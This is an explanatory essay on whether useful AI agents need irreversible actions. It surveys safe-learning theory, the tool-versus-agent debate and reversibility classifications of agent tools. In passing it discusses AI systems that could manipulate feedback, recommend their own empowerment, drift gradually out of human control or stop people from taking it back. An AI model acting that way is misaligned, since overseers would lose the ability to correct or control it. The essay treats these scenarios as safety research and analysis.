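# Do useful AI agents need to take irreversible actions?

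## What the question asks and why recoverability matters

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it do more than produce text, such as run code, send messages, change a customer's record or place an order. Anyone who sets up an agent has to choose which actions to allow, and one cautious rule is to allow only those that somebody can undo.

People disagree about how much useful work an agent could do under that rule. Some argue that it could not do valuable work in business, research or operations, because such work includes many steps that nobody can undo, such as making a payment or giving a dose of medicine. Others reply that most of the value lies in drafts, proposals and reversible changes, and that a person can take the few final steps. The dispute bears on safety because the most familiar way to keep an automated system under control is to find and correct its mistakes, which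 works only if the mistakes do little harm before someone finds them.

### Recoverable, irreversible, consequential

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, notes the lack of an agreed definition and settles on tools that allow a system to take actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also finds no consensus. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adds some independent planning over several steps. Both definitions turn on action, which is what matters here. (Whether a job needs an agent at all, when a passive tool might do, is a separate debate.)

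An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, as when a programmer puts back the previous version of a file. It is compensable if nobody can restore that state exactly but someone can make up for the change at a bounded cost, as when a traveller cancels a hotel room and pays only the cancellation fee. Either kind of action is recoverable if the repair comes before serious harm. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it or make up for it at an acceptable cost.

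A consequential action is one whose outcome matters a great deal, which is different from being irreversible. If an agent emails everyone a reminder of tomorrow's meeting, nobody can unsend it, but if it gives the wrong room, a few people just go to the wrong place. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. An agent that lists an $890 laptop at $89 in an online shop could cost the shop a great deal of money, but an employee who notices before anyone buys can simply correct the price.

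The laptop example also shows that recoverability has a time limit. Once forty customers have paid, the shop must honour the price or cancel the orders and apologise, and neither returns it to where it was that morning. An action's undo window is the time during which someone can still undo it or compensate for it. An escaped error is a mistake that passes review, or that people find only after the undo window has closed.

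Business writing tends to treat high stakes and irreversibility as one property. In a letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, divided decisions into two types. He called the first type one-way doors and described them as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" (Los Angeles Times, 2016, *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure*). IMDA instead asks for human approval of actions that are high-stakes *or* irreversible. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every meeting reminder, because a reminder can't be unsent even though little depends on it.

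### The low-stakes setting

The argument that makes recoverability central to AI safety comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. In 2021 he described a "low-stakes" setting, in which no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a parking app, and no single wrong refund can cost more than $1. People score its recent decisions, and engineers keep retraining it on those scores while it works. The app then opens in a city with different parking rules, and the agent starts to get refunds wrong. Those decisions get bad scores, and retraining corrects the agent without anyone needing to foresee the new rules. By then the company has lost only a little money.

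Christiano also stated the idea formally. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the total outcome, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before engineers have retrained the system on a given decision, and let T be the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its users want, to grow no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant factor. Ignoring the constant, if ρ = $1 and k = 100, the loss over a million decisions is at most $100,000, or ten cents a decision. Over a hundred million decisions it is at most $1 million, or one cent a decision, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls as the system makes more decisions. But if one decision can lose up to $1 million, the bound for the first million decisions is $100 billion, which is too large to be reassuring.

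The square root comes from a known mathematical result about training on a stream of data, but that result covers only convex problems, a well-behaved class that does not include training neural networks. Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for neural networks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that report predicts that agents' autonomy will make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, which would increase the delay k in the formula.

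The low-stakes assumption separates the quality of the training feedback from the rest of the problem. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained that if the feedback is good and each decision is low-stakes, constant retraining is enough to get a good outcome. The system may behave badly for a while in new conditions, but the bad decisions become training data. The remaining difficulty is whether the people who score the decisions can tell which ones were better. His example is an agent that writes an email to the user's friend. The user can judge the email as written, wait for the friend's reply, or look back after three years and ask what the agent did for the friendship. Waiting makes the judgement easier, though Christiano adds that it also gives the system more room to manipulate whatever the user measures. After three years, the user will also rarely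 still be able to undo the agent's action.

The other half of the problem is to avoid even a single disaster. Even if people would recognise a disaster when they saw one, good feedback is not enough, because this kind of training gives guarantees only about average performance. Christiano asks Filan to imagine a system that has an excellent average score but sets out to kill everyone once in a quadrillion decisions. Such a failure can occur because conditions change and a rare situation becomes common, or because the system runs for long enough.

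Christiano prefers this division because the assumption is about the system's setting and assumes nothing about its inner workings. That also makes the division useful outside research. A manager cannot inspect a neural network's goals, but she can check whether the agent can spend more than $50 without a signature and whether last night's database backup restores properly.

Low-stakes and recoverable actions overlap but are not the same. The meeting reminder fits the low-stakes setting because it is trivial, even though nobody can unsend it. The mispriced laptop fits if someone corrects the error in time. A single irreversible and highly consequential action is enough to violate the low-stakes assumption. A rapid series of recoverable actions also violates it if they happen faster than people can repair them.

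Christiano argued that AI could do enormous damage even when the stakes of each decision are low. He pictured a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and thought the damage could still happen if people do not understand the pieces. He told Filan that his default picture of failure is a gradual drift. He compared it to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never come to anything, and who cannot work out whom to hold responsible. By the time people want to take the work back, they may have no comparably efficient way to do it, or the systems may be able to stop them. On a smaller scale, an agent in a purchasing department could adjust supplier terms slightly every week. Each adjustment would be easy to reverse, but after two years the combined change might not be, because the old suppliers have closed and the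 staff who dealt with them have left.

### What follows if useful work needs irreversible actions

If valuable work requires irreversible, consequential actions, we cannot rely on correcting mistakes afterwards to keep that work safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all of learning theory also assumes a learner can recover from any error, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. In their example, a learner chooses between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can find out which is which only by trying, it has no safe way to choose. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing a learner only with the best it could still do after its own mistakes. Plaut and colleagues observe that a learner that has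 already picked the wrong action then counts as a success, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

Small risks also compound when a single failure can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. They score each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiply these chances to get the chance of avoiding it throughout. An agent that is safe 99.99% of the time at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, even though its average safety per step is still 99.99%.

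Their alternative to trial and error is to let the agent ask a human mentor before it acts. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also do their job well in an environment that nobody can reset.

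These theorems are about idealised learners, and their guarantees weaken as situations get more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total loss in the 2025 paper grows with T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). That power is 0.75 for one number and about 0.95 for ten, and at 1 the bound would guarantee nothing. Still, the results show that when nobody can undo an action, safety has to come from something that happens before it, such as a question, an approval or a refusal.

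### Three readings of the claim

"Useful agents need irreversible actions" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often defending different ones.

On the mildest reading, the question asks only whether some valuable work requires irreversible actions. That is hard to deny, since surgery is valuable and a surgeon cannot undo an incision. But this doesn't settle whether an agent must take those actions itself. A surgeon can make the incisions while an agent plans the operation. The work is harder to divide in a self-driving car, because a person cannot approve each turn of the wheel in time.

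A much stronger reading is that *most* of the value of AI agents depends on irreversible actions. Testing this would require comparing an agent that may act freely with a draft-only agent, which prepares work but leaves every irreversible step to a person. The comparison would have to count that person's time. A few striking examples from medicine or driving can't settle the question, because they don't show how much of the total value depends on such actions.

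Competition may also bring irreversible actions whether or not the work needs them. Christiano described the mechanism to Filan using the example of outputs that are likely to be both profitable and dangerous, for reasons that people do not understand. A company that declines to use them leaves money for its competitors, and the people willing to accept the risk end up in control. He was talking about outputs that people cannot evaluate, which is a wider category than irreversible actions, but the same pressure could apply to a firm that makes its agents wait for approval. A small advantage in speed or cost may be enough to create that pressure, even if most of the value does not depend on irreversible actions.

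### The reply at its strongest

In its best version, the reply is that work often ends in an irreversible step, but the agent doesn't have to be the one to take it. On this view, such steps are few and come late, and a person can take them in minutes after the agent has done hours of preparation. Supporters of this view can cite Bezos. In Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, his next letter to shareholders, he wrote that many decisions are reversible "two-way doors" which need only a light process, because being wrong matters little. Gupta (2017), who summarised his advice for *Fortune*, attributes to him the stronger claim that *most* decisions are of this kind, but neither source gives a count.

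In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (its example is an email to a customer), and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This supports the reply, though less strongly than it first appears. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample also over-represents long jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. More importantly, irreversible actions may account for a larger share of the value than of the actions, since the value of two hundred steps may depend on the one email that closes a sale. Also, 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to work under some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, so the 0.8% reflects what people currently let agents do, which may be less than would be useful.

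Scale is also a problem for the reply. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a million actions include about 8,000 that a person must actually review. IMDA describes having a human review and approve every action an agent proposes, but warns that continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. The reply therefore works only if irreversible actions are few enough, and slow enough, for people to handle.

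The answer will differ between a law office and a warehouse, so each line of work needs its own assessment, with the questions taken in order. The first is whether the work needs an agent at all. The second is which of the agent's possible actions are irreversible and where they occur in the work, which requires grading the actions by how far someone can undo them. The third is how the value of drafts and proposals by themselves compares with the cost of human approval and the delay it causes. The fourth is whether the remaining irreversible actions can be made recoverable, since a delay before sending or a refundable booking may remove the problem at lower cost than a reviewer. The fifth is whether the agent may take any actions that are still irreversible without human approval. The last is how hard economic pressure will push people past the limits they have set.

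## Separating the case for agents from the case for irreversible actions

The debate over whether AI systems should act at all began long before today's agents. People who believe useful agents need irreversible actions often borrow from it, but its main texts are about agency and rarely address whether an agent's actions can be undone. A good argument for letting a system act therefore needs further support to justify irreversible actions.

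### Tools that advise and agents that act

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend the institute, which studied the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that its staff assumed such an AI would be an agent, when it could be a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another.

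By Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would do most for some goal, given the data. A tool then summarises the result for the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out. *Tools versus agents*, a commentary on this proposal, describes an AI that is told to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. A person who reads both can reject the first.

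This definition separates suggesting from doing, whether or not the action can be undone. A program that renames ten thousand photographs is an agent, even though its owner can restore the old names with one command. A dosing calculator that only displays a number is a tool, but if a nurse trusts a wrong number and gives the injection, nobody can take the drug out of the patient.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), answered that the summary for the user is much harder to produce than it sounds. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a search through billions of continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check the reasoning. They can still make the protein and test it on cells in a dish, so a cheap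 experiment may replace an explanation that nobody can follow. But advice can also do irreversible harm by itself. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a system that aims for accurate predictions tells a sick man that he will certainly die soon. The man believes it and kills himself, which makes the prediction true.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for human approval. A computer reallocates its memory without it, a car adjusts its fuel mix and corrects a skid, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People aren't consulted because their advice would take too much time or effort, or add too little. He was right, but his examples differ in what happens after a mistake. The computer can reallocate the memory again a moment later. A slightly wrong fuel mix wastes a little petrol, which can't be recovered but hardly matters. A trading firm can sell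 what it bought by mistake, usually at a small loss, though the losses add up if the program repeats the mistake thousands of times. Only the skid correction is clearly irreversible, consequential and too quick for approval, since a wrong one can cause a crash.

### A tool that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a tool might itself propose to become an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at the job than anyone else, so the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

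One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not turn itself into a permanent agent. If someone asks Google Maps for directions to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send them to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but that plan can still make it an agent. He left open how far his simple example applies to real systems.

Suppose Armstrong is right, and a planning tool recommends that a firm let it run the warehouse. The manager can accept most of that recommendation by letting the tool reassign shelves, reorder the picking lists and draft purchase orders, while she signs the orders herself. The warehouse might run a little less efficiently than under the tool's full plan, but we can't tell from Armstrong's argument how much less, because he does not separate the actions she could undo from those she couldn't. He does give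 her a reason to be careful about the handover itself. If the firm dismisses everyone who knows how to run the warehouse by hand, it may be unable to take control back, even if each of the agent's later actions is easy to reverse.

Agents can also develop from tools. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post wrote that he starts with a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little input from him as possible once its answers are reliable. He learned to do this safely only after many errors. Karnofsky partly changed his own view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), where he gave a new reason to expect agents. He wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, though he still thought tools had some potential.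 People have since built many agents, as Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions shows, so the open question is which actions those agents need.

### The learning argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the fullest case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents have two advantages over them. Agents are worth more money, because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its answers. They also become more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose what to compute and what to study. Gwern considers the second advantage more important.

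A system that chooses its own data can learn faster because some data is much more informative than other data. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a glue fails. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs roughly a hundred tests to get within a degree. If it chooses each test, it can try 50 degrees, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so it needs only seven. In the simple kind of problem that Gwern cites, choosing reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), so the advantage grows as the required accuracy rises. Each test ruins a strip of glue, so choosing the tests also reduces the number of ruined strips from about a hundred to seven.

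Gwern finds choices like this at every level of a neural network's work, and most of them are easy to undo:

| Level | What the system chooses | What a bad choice costs |
|---|---|---|
| A single computation | Which parts of an input to examine, and for how long | Some computing time |
| Training | Which examples to study next, and how large a correction to make | Engineers return to a saved copy of the network |
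| Data collection | Which new images to ask a person to label | The labeller's time |
| Network design | How many layers to use, and of what kind | Engineers discard the design |
| An outside environment | A move in a game, a movement of a robot arm, a treatment in a trial | Anything from a lost game to a death |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, illustrates the last row. It first learned to predict moves from human games, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. It was acting as an agent, since it chose moves and learned from their results, but a lost game hurt nobody and the next one began on an empty board. An agent that writes software can have the same freedom in an isolated copy of a company's code. It can delete half the files, see the tests fail, and start again from a fresh copy. The copy must really be isolated, though, because if the agent can still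 charge the company's card or email its customers, those actions will have real effects.

So the learning argument does not show that an agent needs irreversible actions when it can learn in a good copy or simulation. The argument is stronger when no good substitute exists. Gwern points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from their records never sees the situations those mistakes lead to, and may fail badly when it meets one. An agent could learn from such mistakes by making them itself, which is harmless in Go but could kill someone in a hospital.

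Even in a hospital, one party can choose an experiment and another can carry it out. An agent could work out which dose would be most informative to try next, and a doctor could decide whether to give it. Gwern notes that a trial that adapts to its own results can often use a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need, so better choices by the agent may mean fewer irreversible steps overall.

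Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. The same reasoning would show that an agent allowed to act irreversibly can match or beat one that isn't. But the proof doesn't show how large the advantage is, and it could be zero. The proof also holds only if, as Gwern states, the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent cannot safely gather that data by trial and error if one attempt can do irreparable harm, as Plaut and colleagues pointed out.

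### How much of the economic argument survives

Gwern's economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

Suppose an agent spends three hours preparing a contract, and a lawyer then reviews and approves it in six minutes. Skipping her review would save about 3% of the total time. If a better agent prepared the contract in six minutes, skipping the review would halve the total time. If the agent needed only 36 seconds, the work would go eleven times as fast without the review. As agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, so the incentive to remove it grows.

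This is a strong argument against having a person approve every step. But the firm could let the agent search, compare clauses and redraft without asking, and have the lawyer approve only the final contract. That removes all the intermediate waiting, and the agent still takes no irreversible step. One of Gwern's examples shows that agents can be useful without taking irreversible steps. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to take account of later effects. The project's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Each recommendation is low-stakes, because a viewer can ignore it. But the same researcher said that the system could lead users towards a different state, so the case also resembles the gradual drift that Christiano worried about.

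The remaining drawback is the need for final approval. A six-minute wait hardly matters for a contract that took weeks to negotiate, but it rules out high-frequency trading. Gwern argues that no profitable firm in that business can have many people in its decision loops. He thinks this helps explain why faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran up huge losses in 2012 before staff could stop it. Having many decisions to approve creates a similar problem, even when each one can wait a little. According to Gwern, the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that their workload was turning approval into a formality. This example is directly relevant to the dispute because drone strikes are irreversible.

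A harder problem arises if the human reviewer makes the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. If approval adds more errors than it removes, it isn't a safeguard, even when the action is irreversible. But chess programs can play millions of games with a clear result, so it is easy to establish that the person is the weaker partner. Nobody has such a record for an agent that negotiates mergers. Even for airline pilots, Gwern says only that their net contribution to safety is unclear.

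His last point is that people want results. They would rather be taken to their destination than be given good directions for driving there. That favours agents over tools, but the agent's actions may still be reversible. A traveller who wants an agent to book her hotel, for example, can get the same room with a refundable booking.

The economic argument therefore remains strong where irreversible steps are very fast or numerous, but is much weaker where they are slow and rare. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, though he expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain. His essay does not measure that pressure. Measured costs of approval and RAND's growth model are better guides to its size.

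### Valuable systems that leave the action to people

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) denies that progress in AI depends on agents. He describes highly capable AI as a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, in which agents are only one kind of service. An advisory service would offer options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and people would choose among them. Drexler regards human oversight of design work as a source of value, which is plausible for many kinds of work. For example, an architect's client gets the house she wants by choosing between floor plans, so her choice isn't just a delay.

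Drexler also has a partial answer to the problem of manipulative advice. Engineers could train an adviser on how well things would turn out *if* the client accepted its proposal, instead of on how often clients accept, which encourages it to manipulate them. He concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. Even without manipulation, advice can do harm when many people follow it. Gwern points out that when many drivers follow the same navigation app, they can make an area's traffic worse, although each driver is free to ignore it.

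On speed, Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor automated AI research without taking part in every step. He treats applications in the outside world separately because they bring different risks. He also argues that competition gives little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. That may be true of a decision to enter a new market, but it is less reassuring about operational decisions, where a delay of seconds can matter. An owner who just wants money may also prefer an agent that earns it to a set of services he has to direct. In his follow-up to *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, Drexler still saw little added value in general agents, but he thought people would probably develop them. Language models had made such agents easier to build than he had expected.

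The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying to Gwern, accepted that agents are useful and that people need not always stay in the loop, but argued that most of the intelligence comes from training on prediction. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into training it on fixed data to predict the next piece of text. Comparatively little further training turned the predictor into a chatbot.

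If Barak is right, a system can become very capable without taking any action in the world, which weakens the learning argument. But a small amount of extra training may make a model worth paying for. His figure for the share of computation also describes an old model, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Much of that training uses mathematics and programming tasks, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so the change supports the case for agents more than the case for irreversible actions. A system trained only to predict may also come to act as an agent. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents.

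Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further than Barak in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on an agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the chance was too high.

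One objection is that such a system might not stay non-agentic for long, since anyone could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and then takes that action. Research also requires someone to run experiments. The guardrail's estimates would have to be accurate about rare disasters, for which there is the least data.

Even so, the guardrail would let people use agents that take recoverable actions without delay and face the strictest check only before irreversible ones. But the number of irreversible actions would still matter, because the small risks that the guardrail allowed would add up.

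## Grading an agent's actions by how far they can be undone

A guardrail or a reviewer can concentrate on an agent's irreversible actions only if someone has worked out beforehand which ones they are. The name of a tool is a poor guide, because "update record" may change a private note or a customer's credit limit. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. As questions, they are:

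1. Is there a full record of the earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action?
2. Can the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for, restore that state without anyone else's help?
3. Has any outsider seen the change, received it or relied on it?

An agent's action is reversible if the earlier state is recorded, the person running the agent can restore it, and nothing has happened since that restoring it would fail to undo. Suppose an agent changes the delivery address on a customer's account. The system keeps the old address and the clerk who runs the agent can put it back, so the change is reversible until a courier collects a parcel for the new address. A complete record is not enough by itself. If the agent removes a colleague's access to a database, the log may show exactly which rights she had, but if only the IT department can restore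 them, the clerk has to ask and wait.

If an action fails this test, the next step is to decide whether it is compensable or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi add that an action takes the grade of its worst effect, and that an action nobody has examined gets the worst grade. They assume that the tool does what the agent asks, so their grades don't cover software faults. It also helps to write down when the action can no longer be undone, because a grade may hold for only an hour or a day.

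### Four classes and the cost of changing course

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, arrived at a similar classification from a practical problem. Users often change their minds while an agent is halfway through a long job, and some of what it has already done then no longer fits. They sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file or searching a database.
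- *Reversible* actions include creating a file, which the agent can delete.
- *Compensable* actions include booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee, and sending an email, which it can follow with a correction.
- *Irreversible* actions include settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data.

("Idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is also true of deleting a file, so the plain description is the one to go by.)

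Zhai and colleagues then prove that some of the burden of changing course comes from the actions already taken, not from the planner. When a completed action conflicts with the user's new instructions, the repair depends on the kind of action. If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to repair. If it was reversible, the agent only has to perform the inverse, which usually takes little effort. If it was compensable, the agent must carry out the compensation, and no planner can avoid this once the action has happened. If it was irreversible, the agent can no longer satisfy the new instructions in full.

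Each case follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result isn't surprising, but it is useful in practice. Since a better model can't unsend an email, a firm can instead buy tickets it can cancel, or move the email to the end of the job. The proof applies only after the action has happened. A good planner can still make these losses less frequent by booking the hotel last or checking the date with the user first, even if it can't reverse them afterwards.

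To compare jobs, Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio:

reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the job

An agent with eight tools, six of which are idempotent or reversible, has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio has been used to infer that in a job of n actions, at least (1 − ratio) × n will cause some unavoidable loss if the user changes course, which for this agent means at least 50 actions in a job of 200. This assumes that the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it searches 195 times and sends five emails, only five actions carry such a loss. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% irreversible actions suggests that real use is very uneven.

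StreamBench tests the theory on three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps, and the ratio varies from 1 down to 0.25. As soon as the agent takes its first compensable or irreversible action, the user makes a request that conflicts with it. For example, the agent sends out a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue.

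In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, a second model scored the results from 1 to 5. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start averaged 3.79, and one that ignored the mid-task change in instructions averaged 1.99. An agent that added the new instruction to its list and carried on averaged 2.78. An agent that undid what it could and restarted averaged 3.17 but discarded 11.4 completed actions per run. Zhai and colleagues' own method goes back only to the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it, and replans from there. It averaged 3.07, statistically indistinguishable from the restart, and discarded only 0.8 actions per run.

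Having any tools that it could not exactly reverse made a large difference to the agent, but the results do not show quality falling steadily with the ratio. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, their method came within 0.19 points of the agent that knew everything in advance. The gap grew to 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, then narrowed to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. (The paper's text gives the last gap as 0.87, which doesn't match the scores in its table.) The gap narrowed partly because the fully informed agent also did worse. That agent never had to change course, so the jobs with low ratios must have been harder for other reasons too. At the two lowest ratios, repairing the damage scored no better than carrying on.

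The tools were also simulated, so no real guests received a second invitation. With a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper's method scored 2.07 and ignoring the user scored 2.08, because an agent that plans badly gains little from a chance to plan again. The finding about timing is more robust. In simpler runs, with a scripted program in place of the language model, a change of mind caused almost no loss if it came before the first compensable or irreversible action. If it came after the last one, the program could not recover completely even with a full restart. This supports leaving such actions until as late in the job as possible.

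### What a count of tools leaves out

The reversibility ratio counts an agent's tools but doesn't account for what is at stake when the agent uses them. An agent with nine reversible tools and a tenth that sends meeting reminders has a ratio of 0.9, and so does an agent whose tenth tool wires money abroad. A hotel booking with free cancellation and a settled payment also count the same, since neither is exactly reversible. A developer can even raise the ratio without changing what the agent can do, by splitting one search tool into five.

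Researchers in reinforcement learning had already met this problem with simulated robots. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a robot to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without listing every possible kind of damage. One simple method penalises the robot when it can no longer return to an earlier state. But that penalty reaches its maximum as soon as one vase breaks, so it gives the robot no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. They therefore measured how much the robot had put out of reach:

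d = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states of the world. R₁(s) is how easily the robot can reach state s from where it is now, and R₀(s) is how easily it could have reached s if it had done nothing. The sum runs over all the states. Each broken vase increases the penalty because it puts more states out of reach. But every state has the same weight, so breaking an heirloom adds no more to the penalty than breaking a jam jar unless someone adds weights by hand.

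Krakovna and colleagues also explain why a flat ban on irreversible actions fails. A robot can walk round a vase, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. They multiply the penalty by a constant and subtract it from the task reward, so that breaking eggs is worthwhile and breaking the vase is not. Badly designed penalties can also have strange effects. In one of their tests, a robot penalized for any departure from the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it.

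An agent can also learn which actions it can undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to return to the starting state. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how likely it is to get back to that state if the action is taken. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy blocks the action and takes over. In a small grid world, raising the minimum estimate cut manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer.

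Such estimates are much less useful when a mistake is permanent. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) simulated a small vehicle near a sink that pulls harder than the vehicle can push. When the sink was at its largest, nearly every run with the method from *Leave no Trace* ended with the vehicle trapped. When they used a sink of the same size but made its pull weak enough to escape, no run ended with the vehicle trapped. One method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings eventually found a fast route across the sink, but it had also been trapped while exploring.

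To check whether a position was recoverable, Shaik and Venkataraman could save the simulator's exact state and try to get back. A company can't do that with its customers or suppliers, so someone has to grade many of its agents' actions by judgement.

### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's classification is meant for grading an agent's actions by how far they can be undone. It has one more class than Zhai and colleagues' classification, for changes that the agent's principal cannot put right alone.

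| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule for the agent | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore a recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Compensable |
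| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | None |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | Irreversible |

They graded 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. They put 62.1% in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4, which gives a reversibility ratio of 0.68 by Zhai and colleagues' formula. Most of these tools only read, and of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. The ratio therefore seems to give only limited support to the view that agents can do a lot without irreversible actions.

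The 57% figure also has limitations. A tool's grade is based on the broadest thing it can do, so one that can run any database command is in R4 even if an agent uses it only to correct spelling. The figure is also a share of available tools, some of which agents may rarely use. Most importantly, the grades are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance.

To check the draft ratings, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools. He left two unrated because he lacked evidence about how they worked. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, since Sufi is one of the two authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The AI also made mistakes, such as rating a browser's search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option to write the results to a file.

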